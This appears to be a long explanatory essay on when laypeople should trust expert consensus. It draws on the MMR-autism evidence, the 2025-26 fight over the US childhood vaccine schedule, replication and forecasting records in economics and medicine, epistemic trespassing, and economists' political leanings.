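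Kennedy demanded that the journal retract the aluminium study, and the journal refused. Critics pointed out that very few of the children had received no aluminium at all, and that the main analysis stopped at age five, before many children are diagnosed. Both points limit what the study can show. Aluminium is also very unlikely to protect children from autism, so a ratio below 1 suggests that the families still differed in ways the researchers had not fully adjusted for. A bias of a few per cent could also affect the MMR studies, so their true uncertainty is somewhat larger than the intervals imply. Only a much larger bias could hide an effect that mattered to an individual family's decision.

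### The fight over the American committee

On 9 June 2025 Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of ACIP. He said conflicts of interest had damaged the committee and replacing everyone would restore public trust. The complaint had some historical basis. Genevieve Kanter and colleagues (2025) found that about 43% of members reported a financial conflict in 2000, but the figure fell to 5% by 2024. Kennedy also removed representatives of medical societies from the working groups, calling the societies special interests.

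The new committee voted in September 2025 to move COVID-19 vaccines from routine use to shared decision-making. In December it voted 8 to 3 to make the hepatitis B vaccine an individual decision for babies whose mothers had tested negative for the virus. On 5 January 2026 the CDC's acting director, Jim O'Neill, cut the number of routinely recommended childhood vaccines from 17 to 11, on the advice of the heads of three other health agencies and without involving ACIP. The Congressional Research Service report *The 2026 Childhood Immunization Schedule* confirms that the methods and timetable also departed from earlier practice.

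The government's main argument was a comparison with other rich countries. *Realigning United States Core Childhood Vaccine Recommendations*, an executive order President Trump issued in May 2026, cited an official assessment which found that the United States recommended more childhood vaccines than any comparable country, and more than twice as many doses as some European ones. According to the assessment, most of these countries keep vaccination rates high through education and public trust, without compulsory vaccination. The order also kept every vaccine on the schedule free for patients, and cited parental authority and religious freedom.

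The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), the main professional body for American pediatricians, sued along with other medical groups. On 16 March 2026 Murphy found that they were likely to win on two points. The CDC had changed the schedule without the committee that Congress had written into the relevant laws, and had not explained why. The new committee also probably broke a law that requires advisory panels to be fairly balanced. Only six of its 15 members appeared to have meaningful experience with vaccines, and the judge named six others who appeared to have none, including a psychiatrist and an emergency doctor. The government replied that all the members had advanced degrees and wide clinical and research experience. Murphy accepted that they might be experts in their own fields but said the committee needed experts on vaccines.

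The judge suspended the January schedule, three of the committee's votes and 13 of Kennedy's appointments. The Arizona Public Health Association pointed out that the ruling concerned how the government had made its decisions and left open whether the changes were scientifically sound. During the case, a government lawyer argued that courts could not review the CDC's vaccine advice even if that advice encouraged people to catch measles. If that argument is correct, an official recommendation does not guarantee that anyone qualified has checked it.

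The government appealed only against the block on the appointments. In their *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (2026), the Justice Department lawyers Stanley Woodward and Matthew Zorn complained that a single judge had frozen the national immunisation system. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reported on the hearing of 6 October, where the government said it could not safely appoint anyone while a court might block them, and the committee had not met since March. Some appeal judges doubted Murphy's order, and Chief Judge David Barron said it did not explain why blocking the appointees was legally justified. The medical groups' lawyer answered that the block protected public health. The court did not rule that day.

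Meanwhile Trump had acted without the committee. The White House's *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026), an order he signed on 10 August, recommends 11 vaccines for all children and blames the lawsuit for delaying earlier instructions. It asks states to consider changing their school requirements to match. It also recommends splitting MMR into three injections, as Wakefield proposed in 1998, once separate vaccines are available in the country. Trust for America's Health's *Statement in Response to Executive Order on Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026) objected that the order bypassed decades of independent expert review and created needless barriers to vaccination.

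### Whose advice to follow

American parents who want to follow expert advice on vaccines now have several versions to choose from. The CDC's earlier vaccine schedule has been back in force since the March ruling, but the president has endorsed a shorter one. The AAP publishes its own, which recommends routine protection against 18 diseases. Healthbeat's *Anti-vaccine polices may be slowing, but the damage could be lasting* (2026) reports that the AAP attached a note saying it does not endorse the CDC's version. Some states have adopted the schedules of medical societies.

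The three schedules hardly differ on the question that worries Martin. All three, including the one the president signed, recommend vaccinating every child against measles, mumps and rubella. They disagree about whether to give the MMR vaccine as one injection or three. The Danish and American studies found no increase in autism after the combined vaccine, so separate injections would not reduce any known risk of autism. A child would also go longer without full protection while waiting for the second and third.

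Most of the dispute over the schedule is about which vaccines are worth giving to everyone, rather than whether they are safe. Denmark recommends fewer vaccines than the United States, yet much of the best evidence that vaccines do not cause autism comes from Danish researchers. Danish health authorities left some vaccines off their schedule mainly because they judged the diseases too rare or too mild in Denmark. A parent who prefers the Danish schedule can therefore accept everything that researchers have found about vaccine safety.

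Whether the Danish schedule suits American children is much less clear. For hepatitis B, Denmark vaccinates mainly babies at higher risk, such as those whose mothers carry the virus, and relies on testing nearly all pregnant women. The United States has recommended a dose for every newborn since 1991, because some women are not tested and tests miss some infected mothers. About 90% of babies infected at birth develop a lifelong infection, which can lead to liver cancer. Kennedy's committee could point out that the risk is small for a baby whose mother has tested negative. To compare the two policies, a committee would need to know how often infected mothers go undetected in the United States, which is the sort of evidence ACIP's working groups used to assemble.

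For advice on the schedule, the AAP and the earlier CDC committee are better guides than the president's order, because both relied on people with relevant training who followed a published method. Government assessors did compare schedules abroad, but the committee that would normally have checked whether the comparison held for American children was not involved. The AAP has weaknesses too. It accepts donations from vaccine manufacturers, and Kennedy called its schedule "corporate-friendly". YubaNet reports that medical societies representing more than a million clinicians have endorsed the schedule, but the endorsement came from a dozen or so organisations and does not show that a million people examined the evidence.

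If Martin worries about the influence of company money, he can look at countries where the government pays for vaccines and has good reason to avoid buying useless ones. Britain's National Health Service and Denmark's public health system both offer MMR to all children, so he can follow either country's advice on it and reach the same answer as he would from American paediatricians. On hepatitis B, the two countries differ from each other and from the United States, so he should ask his own doctor about his family's circumstances, including whether the baby's mother has been tested and how reliable the test was.

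## How often expert consensus has been wrong

Ruth can reply to her friend that economists failed to predict the 2008 financial crisis. Martin can point out that doctors in the 1990s gave hormones to millions of healthy women, partly to protect their hearts, until a large trial found no protection. Both are appealing to a track record with examples they picked themselves.

### What a fair record needs

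To judge how reliable a field is, someone has to list its claims before knowing which ones were right. Otherwise famous mistakes will be overrepresented, because people rarely write about medical advice that turned out to be right. There must also be a way to check the claims without relying on the same experts, and the claims should resemble the one in dispute.

The last condition causes the most trouble, because of what philosophers call the reference class problem. The claim that the MMR vaccine does not cause autism can be grouped with claims in medicine, claims in vaccine research, claims based on observational studies, or claims that a product does not cause a particular harm. The error rate could differ among these groups. A narrower group resembles the claim more closely but contains fewer cases, so its error rate is harder to estimate.

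The same set of errors can produce very different rates, depending on which total they are divided by. For *A decade of reversal*, Prasad and colleagues (2013) read every original article that one leading medical journal published between 2001 and 2010. They counted 146 reversals, in which a study finds that an established practice is no better than a lesser one. These made up 7% of the journal's 2,044 articles, or 11% of the 1,344 that concerned a medical practice. But only 363 articles tested a practice that doctors already used, and of those, 40% reversed it, 38% confirmed it and the rest were inconclusive.

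The 40% figure is the most relevant of these for a patient wondering about an existing treatment, but it doesn't mean that 40% of existing treatments are useless. Researchers tend to run trials of practices that somebody doubts, not of undisputed ones such as setting broken legs.

### Replication in economics

Economists rarely find out for certain whether a claim about a policy was true, so researchers have instead measured whether others can reproduce published results, which is easier.

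Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in Economics*, repeated all 18 experiments of a common design that two leading journals had published between 2011 and 2014. They tested the most important finding in each paper, published their plans in advance, and recruited enough participants to have at least a 90% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. Eleven of the 18 experiments (61%) again gave a statistically significant effect in the same direction, compared with the 92% or so expected if every original finding had been true and accurately measured. The new effects averaged 66% of the original size. In a betting market on the results, other economists had predicted, on average, that 75% of the experiments would succeed.

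In a similar project in psychology, only 36% of studies replicated. But the economics project covered just 18 experiments, so the true rate for experiments like these could plausibly lie anywhere between 39% and 80%. Economists also had no settled view on the questions tested, such as how people bid in auctions and what causes price bubbles, so a failed replication doesn't show that expert consensus was wrong.

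A much larger American programme, SCORE, covered the social sciences as a whole. According to Karolinska Institutet's *Half of social science results cannot be replicated* (2026), 865 researchers analysed nearly 3,900 articles. One part of the programme used new evidence to test 274 claims from 164 papers, and about half of the papers replicated (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, 2026). Economics had the lowest rate of six disciplines, at 42.5%, but only 24 of the papers were in economics, so the plausible range is about 25% to 62%. The differences between disciplines were no larger than chance could produce.

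The Karolinska headline goes too far, because a failed replication does not show that a result is false. Tyner and colleagues warn that the second study may have missed a real effect or differed from the first in an important way. They also applied 13 definitions of successful replication, which gave rates from 29% to 75%. The highest rate came from pooling the old and new results, which uses the original result as part of the evidence that it replicated. Several of the lowest came from definitions that count a replication as a failure if its effect is either much larger or much smaller than the original.

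Brodeur and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, tested whether results hold up under other reasonable analyses of the same data. They took 110 recent papers, 79 of them in economics, from journals that require researchers to share their data. They reproduced the published numbers about 85% of the time. When they changed the analysis, 71% of the significant estimates in economics remained significant in the same direction. When they added new data, such as a later wave of the same survey, the figure was 87%. They say their reproduction rates may be an upper bound, because the journals were unusually strict and the papers were not a random sample. More experienced teams also found more problems.

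A layperson could read that between 43% and 87% of economic results hold up, depending on the method and the kind of paper. These figures all measure the reliability of individual papers. A consensus usually rests on many papers, so it could be more reliable than any one of them, unless they share a weakness.

Economic studies may well share a flaw, because most are too small for the effects they are looking for. A study's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists, and researchers conventionally aim for 80%. *The power of bias in economics research* (Ioannidis, Stanley and Doucouliagos, 2016) collected 64,076 estimates from more than 6,700 studies. It used the average estimate in each of 159 bodies of research as a guide to the true effect, then calculated each study's chance of detecting an effect of that size. The median power was 18% or less. The paper cites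 averages of 35% in psychology and 21% in neuroscience, which are also low but higher than in economics.

Low statistical power leads to exaggerated results. Suppose the true effect is exactly as large as a study's standard error, the typical size of its chance error. The study's power, its chance of getting a significant result, is then about 17%. An estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, so any significant estimate is roughly double the true effect or larger. If journals prefer significant results, readers mostly see the exaggerated ones. Ioannidis and colleagues found that nearly 80% of reported effects were exaggerated, typically by a factor of two, and a third of them by a factor of four or more. Marginal Revolution's *Department of Uh-Oh, economic research edition* (2024) quotes a later study of 31 leading journals that found median power of only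 7%.

Studies exaggerate the size of an effect more often than they get its direction wrong. In Brodeur and colleagues' project, only about 7% of reanalyses reversed the direction of the original result. Ruth should therefore be more sceptical of an economist who says that rent control cuts the supply of rented housing by a particular percentage than of one who says only that it cuts the supply.

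Publication bias gives a layperson a better argument for rejecting economists' views. Ioannidis and colleagues count the preference for results that agree with conventional theory as a form of this bias. If journals were reluctant to print studies in which rent control did no harm, even a careful reader would be too confident in the textbook view. Systematic reviews usually address this problem by pooling studies. This is often possible, since most of the 159 bodies of research they examined included at least one study with adequate power, but at least a fifth had none.

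### Forecasts and causal claims

The 2008 crisis belongs to a different record, that of economic forecasting, which is poor. Prakash Loungani (2001), an economist at the International Monetary Fund, compared private forecasts for 63 countries with what happened in the 1990s and found that forecasters had predicted only two of 60 recessions a year ahead. He later extended the study to 2014 with Zidong An and João Tovar Jalles. They found that forecasters usually expected a bad year but greatly underestimated the damage until the year was almost over, and that official forecasters did no better than private ones. Forecasters also raise false alarms. In October 2022, economists surveyed by the *Wall Street Journal* put the chance of an American recession within a year at 63% on average, but the economy grew by almost 3% in 2023.

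How often forecasters are wrong also depends on how their forecasts are scored. If a recession comes one year in ten, a forecaster who predicts growth every year is right 90% of the time and misses every recession. It is also doubtful whether these forecasts amount to a consensus. The firm that collects them publishes their average as the "consensus", but an average can be calculated even when forecasters disagree.

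Predicting a recession means predicting bank failures, wars and oil prices as well as how an economy will respond to them. A causal claim is narrower, because it only compares what happens under a policy with what would have happened without it. Doctors know that smoking causes lung cancer, but they can't say which smokers will get it or when. The economists' claim about the rent freeze is causal, so their failure to foresee 2008 is poor evidence against it. That failure is still somewhat relevant, since part of it came from misunderstanding causes. In 2006, for example, the IMF reported a growing view that banks had made the financial system more resilient by spreading credit risk among more investors.

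Brexit gave economists a rare chance to predict the effect of a policy on a whole economy before it happened. Shortly before the referendum in June 2016, Ipsos MORI polled more than 600 British economists for the *Observer*, and 88% thought that leaving the European Union (EU) would damage growth over the following five years. This consensus rested on trade models and on past evidence that trade barriers make countries less productive. Nobody had direct evidence, because no large economy had ever left such a bloc.

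In its short-run forecast of May 2016, the British Treasury predicted that a vote to leave the European Union would cause an immediate recession. It expected output after two years to be 3.6% lower than it would otherwise have been, with about 500,000 more people out of work. Instead, the economy kept growing and unemployment fell. The Treasury had not allowed for any response by the Bank of England, which cut interest rates that August, but that probably does not explain the whole error.

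The longer-run forecasts, which put the eventual loss of output at about 4% on average, did much better. *The Economic Impact of Brexit* (Bloom, Bunn and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the loss was 4% to 6% by 2021 and 6% to 8% by 2025. The higher figure in each range comes from comparing Britain with 33 similar countries, and the lower from comparing about 7,000 British firms, some of which had many more links with the EU before the vote than others.

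The comparison between countries cannot fully separate Brexit from the pandemic, and it depends on how the researchers weight the countries. In one of their five weightings, the United States, which grew unusually fast, makes up 61% of the imaginary Britain. The five results range from 6% to 10%. The comparison between firms avoids these problems, but it assumes that Brexit did not affect firms without EU links, which probably makes the loss look too small. In the later version of their paper, Bloom and colleagues lowered the top of the range for lost investment from 18% to 13% but kept the same range for output.

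Other economists think the loss is smaller. The Office for Budget Responsibility, which makes the government's official forecasts, puts it at 4% (China Daily, 2025). Jessop, in *What the NBER gets wrong on the ‘Economic Impact of Brexit’*, calls the 8% figure almost entirely wrong but accepts that it would be odd to insist on no negative effects. If the official figure is right, the 2016 forecasts were very accurate. If Bloom and colleagues are right, the forecasts underestimated the loss. Either way, economists were right about the direction, although 52% of voters went against their advice. Some of those voters would have accepted a loss of income in exchange for leaving, so the vote alone doesn't show that they rejected the forecast.

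The forecasters may have been right partly for the wrong reason. Most expected the damage to come from reduced trade. Bloom and colleagues think that uncertainty and the time managers spent preparing did more harm at first, and trade in goods with the EU fell sharply only in 2021. A sceptic could also object that economists are judging their own forecasts, since nobody can observe how Britain would have fared in the EU. That objection is fair, and it applies to most large economic policies.

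### Reversals in medicine

Medicine has a better way of finding its errors, because researchers can often test a treatment in a randomised trial. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) found 396 reversals of established practice in 3,017 trials. That is 13% of all the trials, but 1,373 of them tested new practices. The share is 24% among the 1,644 trials of established practices, well below the 40% that Prasad and colleagues found in a single journal. Systematic reviews confirmed 53% of the 396 reversals and were inconclusive on 28%, and nobody had reviewed the rest.

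The rate is lower still in cancer medicine. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* covers leading cancer journals from 2009 to 2018 and reports reversals in 64 of 495 trials of established practices, or 13%. Some of the difference may come from the choice of journals, but cancer and intensive care patients would still be wrong to use the same figure.

Experts did not necessarily agree on a practice that was later reversed, either. Doctors may use a treatment out of habit, or because nothing better is available. The three best-known cases differ a good deal in how much experts agreed.

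Professional bodies backed hormone therapy, and in 1992 the American College of Physicians advised that it was likely to benefit women at increased risk of heart disease. In the observational studies behind this advice, women who took hormones had far less heart disease than women who didn't, but they were also healthier and better off to begin with. The Women's Health Initiative randomly assigned 16,608 women to combined hormones or a placebo, and stopped this trial early in 2002 because breast cancer had risen among the women taking hormones. Their rate of heart disease had also risen slightly. Doctors still prescribe hormones for the symptoms of menopause, so the reversal concerned their use to prevent chronic disease. American regulators had never approved them for protecting the heart.

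**Peanut avoidance** rested on much less evidence. British advisers in 1998 and the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) in 2000 told families with a history of allergies to keep peanuts away from children until the age of three. They reasoned that a child who had not yet eaten a food would be less likely to become allergic to it. No trial had tested this, and the AAP withdrew the advice in 2008 for lack of evidence. Then George Du Toit, Gideon Lack and colleagues (2015) assigned 640 infants at high risk of allergy either to eat peanut regularly or to avoid it. By the age of five, 17% of those who avoided it were allergic, against 3% of those who ate it. The committees had agreed on a plausible guess, so their agreement was little evidence that the advice was right, and it turned out to be harmful.

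**RotaShield** was the first vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. American regulators licensed it in August 1998, and ACIP recommended it for all babies. Experts agreed, correctly and on the basis of randomised trials, that it worked. Its safety was less certain. In the trials, five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, a dangerous bowel blockage, compared with one of about 4,600 given a placebo, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. By July 1999 the national monitoring system had received 15 reports of the condition after vaccination, and the CDC advised doctors to stop using the vaccine. In October ACIP withdrew its recommendation and the manufacturer took RotaShield off the market. Later studies estimated the risk at roughly one case in 10,000 vaccinated infants.

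Martin could count RotaShield against vaccine experts, because they recommended a vaccine that harmed some children. But they also noticed a harm that affected one child in 10,000, and they acted within a year of licensing. Before regulators approved the next two rotavirus vaccines, the manufacturers tested each in more than 60,000 infants. However, this harm was easier to detect than a link with autism would be, because intussusception is rare and usually appeared within two weeks of the first dose. Autism is common and parents notice it gradually, so doctors' reports would be a poor way to detect a link, and researchers needed the large Danish studies to look for one.

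Cardiology offers something closer to a fair record, because its committees write their claims down. Mark Neuman and colleagues took 619 of the strongest recommendations in American heart guidelines and checked what happened to them in a later edition. Internal Medicine World Report gives the counts. The committees kept 495 (80%), downgraded or reversed 57 (9%) and omitted 67 (11%). American College of Cardiology's *Durability of Class I ACC AHA Clinical Practice Guideline* (2014) breaks the results down by evidence:

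| What the recommendation rested on | Share kept in the later edition |
|---|---|
| Several randomised trials | 90.5% |
| One randomised trial, or observational studies | 81.0% |
| Expert opinion | 73.7% |

After the researchers allowed for differences between guidelines, the middle group did no better than expert opinion. In both groups, the odds of a recommendation being lost were about three times those in the group with several trials. Keeping or dropping a recommendation does not prove it right or wrong, since a later committee may repeat an earlier one's mistake or drop sound advice because it has become too obvious to mention. Still, a layperson has more reason to trust agreement among heart specialists when several trials support it. Such support is less common than patients may suppose. For instance, *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology*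 reports that under a tenth of recommendations in guidelines on heart rhythm disorders have the best grade of evidence.

### Comparing the two fields

The 42.5% replication rate in economics and the 80% of heart recommendations that survived do not show that medicine is twice as reliable, because the first figure concerns individual papers and the second concerns committee advice. Comparing the same kind of evidence from both fields gives a different impression.

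| What researchers checked | Economics | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Positive published findings, tested again with new data | 61% of 18 laboratory experiments succeeded; 42.5% of 24 papers of various kinds | 40% of 97 findings in preclinical cancer research succeeded |
| Established practices, tested in trials | No comparable count | 40% of 363, 24% of 1,644 and, in cancer medicine, 13% of 495 reversed |
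| Expert positions, compared with later ones | Five of seven large majorities in the 1990 AEA survey still held in 2020 | 80% of 619 heart recommendations kept |

Single findings replicate about equally badly in both fields. *The Quantification of Replicability* (2026) describes a 2021 project that repeated preclinical cancer experiments and found that the typical effect shrank by 85%. Preclinical research is done in laboratories, before anyone tests a treatment on patients, so this isn't evidence about vaccines in use. But it does show that economists aren't unusual in publishing results that others can't reproduce.

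The third row is weaker evidence than it looks, because seven majorities are far too few to give a reliable percentage and the AEA survey covers thirty years, while the heart guidelines cover a single revision. Economists have moved away from the textbook view of the minimum wage, but it is still disputed whether they were wrong in 1990.

The gap in the middle of the table matters most. Economists have run many randomised trials of programmes such as small loans or cash payments to poor families, but nobody assigns rent freezes to cities at random. A mistaken consensus on rents could therefore last much longer than one on a heart drug. Medicine's long list of reversals is partly a sign that it has a good way of finding its errors, so the lack of such a list in economics is no reason to think economists have made fewer.

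The type of evidence is a better basis for comparison than the field. Repeated randomised trials have a good record wherever researchers can use them. Observational studies have a mixed record in both fields. Martin has a serious point here, because the evidence on MMR and autism is observational, like the evidence that misled doctors about hormones. In the hormone studies, healthier women chose the treatment, and that bias was large enough to make a useless preventive treatment look very effective. Research on MMR can have the same kind of bias, but the figures from Yokohama do not depend on which families chose the vaccine. Most economic claims about whole cities or countries also rely on observational evidence, with fewer cases.

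### Do past errors justify general distrust?

The philosopher Larry Laudan (1981) listed once-successful theories that scientists later abandoned. Some philosophers infer from such lists that scientists will probably abandon today's theories too. The everyday version of this argument is that experts were sure about hormones and peanuts and turned out to be wrong, so nobody should care how sure they are about vaccines or rents.

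This argument itself depends on experts. Martin knows the advice on peanuts was wrong only because he believes the trial that Du Toit and colleagues ran, and the doctors who accepted it. He can consistently say that later experts with better evidence are more reliable than earlier ones with worse evidence. But that is a reason to judge a consensus by the evidence behind it, which favours the current view of MMR, since researchers have tested it many times since 1998.

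An error rate does not help anyone who lacks a better source. If a heart patient had rejected every recommendation that rested only on expert opinion, the weakest kind of evidence, later committees would have disagreed with nearly three quarters of those rejections. A known error rate of 20% would justify holding a view with 80% confidence, but it would not tell the patient which recommendations were mistaken.

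The historical argument has some force. The AAP gave its advice on peanuts without warning parents that it was a guess, and fifteen years passed before a trial showed the advice to be harmful. A parent who had asked what trials supported it would have learned that there were none, and could reasonably have given it little weight even though the doctors agreed. The RotaShield case also justifies some caution about rare harms in the first year or two of a new vaccine, but not about MMR, which American children have received since 1971.

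Ruth's appeal to 2008 is weaker than either of these, since it concerns a forecast and the friend's claim is about the effect of a policy. The Brexit forecasts are a closer comparison because they predicted a policy's effects, and economists got the direction right and the timing wrong. One case can't show how often economists are wrong, but this one doesn't support her. She would do better to ask how many cities economists have studied after a rent freeze, how they separated its effects from everything else happening there, and whether journals would have published the opposite result.

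## Facts, values and politics in expert claims

Suppose Ruth accepts that a rent freeze would leave her city with fewer homes to rent. She could still support the freeze, because whether a policy is good depends partly on what people ought to want. Economists have studied what a freeze would do, but it is much less clear that anyone should defer to them about what to want.

### Splitting a policy claim

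A descriptive claim is about what is or would be the case, and a normative claim is about what ought to be done or valued. The philosopher David Hume complained in 1740 that writers on morality slip from "is" to "ought" without explaining the step. People who argue about policy often do the same.

Rebecca Diamond and colleagues (2019) examined what happened after San Francisco extended rent control to small apartment buildings in 1994. Tenants in those buildings moved about 20% less, so more of them kept their homes. Their landlords reduced the supply of rented housing by 15% by selling to owner-occupiers or redeveloping, which probably raised rents for everyone else. Concluding that the law was bad also requires judging that cheaper homes for later arrivals matter more than security for existing tenants, which no housing data could establish.

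| Policy claim | Descriptive parts | Normative parts |
|---|---|---|
| Rent control is bad policy | How much it saves the tenants it covers; how many homes landlords withdraw | Whether present tenants' security matters more than newcomers' rents |
| This vaccine should be mandatory | How well it works; how often it does harm; whether compulsion raises vaccination rates | How far a government may overrule parents to protect other people's children |
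| Tariffs are bad policy | Who pays them; how they affect prices and jobs | Whether gains to many consumers justify some workers losing their jobs |

The Clark Center's statement about the New York freeze was descriptive, so Ruth could agree with all 32 economists who rejected it and still support a freeze to protect people like her two friends. But if she supports it because she expects affordable homes to become easier to find, she disagrees with the economists about a fact. She can tell which reason is hers by asking whether solid evidence of a shrinking supply would change her mind.

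Martin could likewise accept everything researchers have found about the MMR vaccine and still oppose making it compulsory. The British, Danish and French governments accept the same evidence, but Britain and Denmark offer MMR without requiring it, while France has required it for young children since 2018. Martin's worry, however, is that the vaccine causes autism, and views on parental rights have no bearing on whether it does.

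Some words combine factual and value claims. When economists agree that tariffs reduce "general economic welfare", they usually mean that the total losses in dollars exceed the gains, counting each dollar the same whoever gains or loses it. Martin can trust them on the sum but still has to decide for himself how much a steelworker's job matters. Similarly, "safe" means that the remaining risk is small enough to accept.

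### Epistemic trespassing

Worsnip points out that an economist who knows which policies maximise national output has no special knowledge of whether to maximise output rather than equality. An epidemiologist who knows how COVID-19 spreads is no better able than other people to weigh the risk of infection against the harm to a child who misses school.

*Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) describes experts who judge questions in a field where they lack competence. One example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel prizes for chemistry and peace and then insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Trials found no such benefit, and Pauling accused the medical establishment of fraud. In Ballantyne's account, an expert has enough evidence to answer a field's questions and enough skill to interpret that evidence, and Pauling had both in chemistry but not in medicine.

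Trespassing is easy to miss when a question needs evidence or skills from several fields. Whether a vaccine should be mandatory depends on immunology, on how parents react to compulsion, on the law and on ethics. An immunologist who answers from immunology alone leaves out most of what matters. Ballantyne argues that someone who notices she has done this has a reason to be less confident in her opinion, even though she has learned nothing new about vaccines.

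An expert who makes claims outside her own field might argue that the other field has nothing useful to offer, as most of us would say of astrology. She might also argue that her own evidence settles the matter, or that her skills carry over. Ballantyne thinks these defences rarely work. An economist could use the first by denying that anyone has expertise about values. That may be true, but then the economist's values carry no more authority than Ruth's.

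Experts can avoid the problem by making their advice conditional. An economist might say that *if* the aim is to make affordable homes easier to find, a freeze will not help. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (Satta, 2022) quotes a similar rule from the philosopher Mikkel Gerken, that experts speaking outside their field should qualify what they say whenever listeners might take it for expert testimony.

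The economics writer Noah Smith objects, in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, that Ballantyne never explains who decides which experts own a question, and overlooks the good that outsiders can do. This is a fair warning about rent control, since planners, lawyers and sociologists study housing too. But Ballantyne allows experts to investigate other fields and objects mainly to confident opinions about them. Even if it is unsettled which experts own the subject of housing, economists don't own the question of what a city owes its tenants.

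### Are there moral experts?

Some philosophers think that laypeople should defer on moral questions too. The dispute is about what Worsnip calls pure moral deference, which is deference on the moral questions that remain once everyone agrees on the facts. Alison Hills (2009) argues against it. Someone who believes that eating meat is wrong only because a wise friend told her so does not understand why it is wrong, and Hills thinks this understanding is a large part of what morality requires. David Enoch (2014) defends deference on the ground that our moral mistakes harm other people. If your friend judges such matters better than you do, ignoring her makes you more likely to wrong somebody, and wanting to think for yourself is not a good reason to take that risk.

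Enoch's argument is strong if a better judge is available, but a layperson has few ways to identify one. She cannot check a moral adviser's record as she could check a forecaster's. Training in philosophy is an uncertain guide too. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012) found that the order of a series of moral dilemmas affected professional philosophers' answers about as much as other people's. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 survey, philosophers split fairly evenly among the three main theories of right and wrong.

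So even if there are moral experts, they have no consensus for Ruth to follow on how to weigh present tenants against newcomers. Worsnip adds that the experts on a moral question need not be the people who know the related facts. An economist might be a wise judge of fairness, but a doctorate in economics would not be evidence of it.

### What economists value

The AEA survey includes normative statements, and economists increasingly agree on some of them. The table gives the percentage who agreed, with or without a proviso.

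| Statement | 1990 | 2000 | 2011 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The distribution of income in the US should be more equal | 68 | 68 | 77 | 86 |
| Antitrust laws should be enforced vigorously | 70 | 73 | 87 | 93 |
| Government spending should be reduced relative to GDP | 61 | 49 | 55 | 43 |

The 86% mainly shows what the economists who answered would like, and is not an expert finding that incomes ought to be more equal. It is also weak evidence about facts, because an economist who thought that greater equality would wreck the economy would probably not want it. Part of the rise may come from changed beliefs about such effects. The share of respondents who rejected the claim that the distribution of income has little effect on stability and growth rose from 53% in 2000 to 78% in 2020. American incomes had also become less equal since 1990, so a person with the same ideal throughout could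 have answered no in 1990 and yes in 2020.

Another possibility is that economists have moved to the left. Geide-Stevenson and La Parra Perez could not test this because the earlier surveys did not report respondents' politics. In the 2020 sample, 47% of those who answered the question called themselves liberal or very liberal, 42% moderate and 11% conservative or very conservative. Liberals alone cannot account for the 86%, because even if all of them agreed, about three quarters of the moderates and conservatives must have agreed too.

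### Do economists' politics affect their answers?

Liberal economists outnumber conservative ones four to one, so economists might share a political bias. That bias would make their agreement weaker evidence if it affected their answers to descriptive questions.

Javdani and Chang (2023), in *Who said or what said?*, tested whether economists judge a claim by who made it. They asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries to rate their agreement with 15 statements on a scale from 1 to 5. Everyone read the same statements, mostly by prominent mainstream economists, but each was randomly shown with a mainstream name, a less mainstream name or no name. For one statement, the two names were Sigmund Freud and the free-market economist Friedrich Hayek.

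Participants' agreement with claims averaged 3.6 when the claims carried a mainstream name. It was 0.26 points lower with a less mainstream name and about 0.41 points lower with none. A fall of 0.26 is equivalent to 26 people in every 100 moving one step down the scale, say from "agree" to "neutral". Yet 82% of participants said that people should reject a claim only on its substance.

Some of this may be reasonable, since a reader who is unsure about a difficult passage can sensibly give some weight to a name she trusts, as laypeople do with experts. Javdani and Chang doubt that this fully explains the effect, because it depended on the reader's politics. The less mainstream sources mostly stood to the left of the mainstream ones. Switching to them lowered agreement by 0.05 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the answers varied) among economists on the far left, and by 0.36 among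 those on the far right. Removing the name lowered agreement by 0.33 to 0.40 in every political group, which looks more like respect for authority than politics.

Only about 15% of the economists Javdani and Chang invited took part. They also chose long, many-sided statements because they expected bias to show more easily in them, so the effect could be smaller for a plain statement about rents. Even the full shift of a quarter of a step could not produce a vote of 32 to 3.

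Politics may also affect research. Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (*Political Language in Economics*, 2024) used campaign donations and petitions to infer the politics of 2,471 economists, then trained a program to predict those politics from the wording of the economists' papers. Right-leaning authors wrote more about stock returns, for example, and left-leaning ones more about child care. Given one economist from each side who was not in its training data, the program told them apart about 70% of the time.

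Jelveh and colleagues next took 237 papers that estimated quantities relevant to policy, such as how many jobs a minimum wage destroys. The estimates tended to favour the policies that the authors' predicted politics would favour. To show the size of the effect, they used a standard formula for the top tax rate that raises the most revenue:

best top rate = 1 / (1 + 1.5e)

Here e measures how strongly high earners' taxable income falls when their taxes rise. The average estimate of e was 0.31, which gives a rate of 68%. Moving from the most left-leaning author in this area to the most right-leaning raises the estimate by about 0.24, which lowers the rate from 77% to 60%.

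They found no such link for quantities that had no bearing on policy, which suggests that the pattern is political. But when they used only authors whose politics they knew directly, they had a few dozen papers and could not distinguish the link from chance. The correlation also does not show that politics came first. The economist Bryan Caplan suggests in *Me on Economists' Ideological Divide* that economists may choose an ideology because it fits what they believe about the economy. But he also remarks, in *IGM, Economic Consensus, and Partisan Bias*, that most economists he has met picked a party long before they studied economics.

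The best evidence that ideology matters little comes from the Clark Center panel, where Gordon and Dahl found no rival camps. Jelveh and colleagues found that members of the same panel whose writing leaned right gave more conservative answers. Both results can be correct, because Gordon and Dahl tested whether the answers varied more than chance would allow, while Jelveh and colleagues had separate information on members' political leanings, which makes a slight tilt easier to detect.

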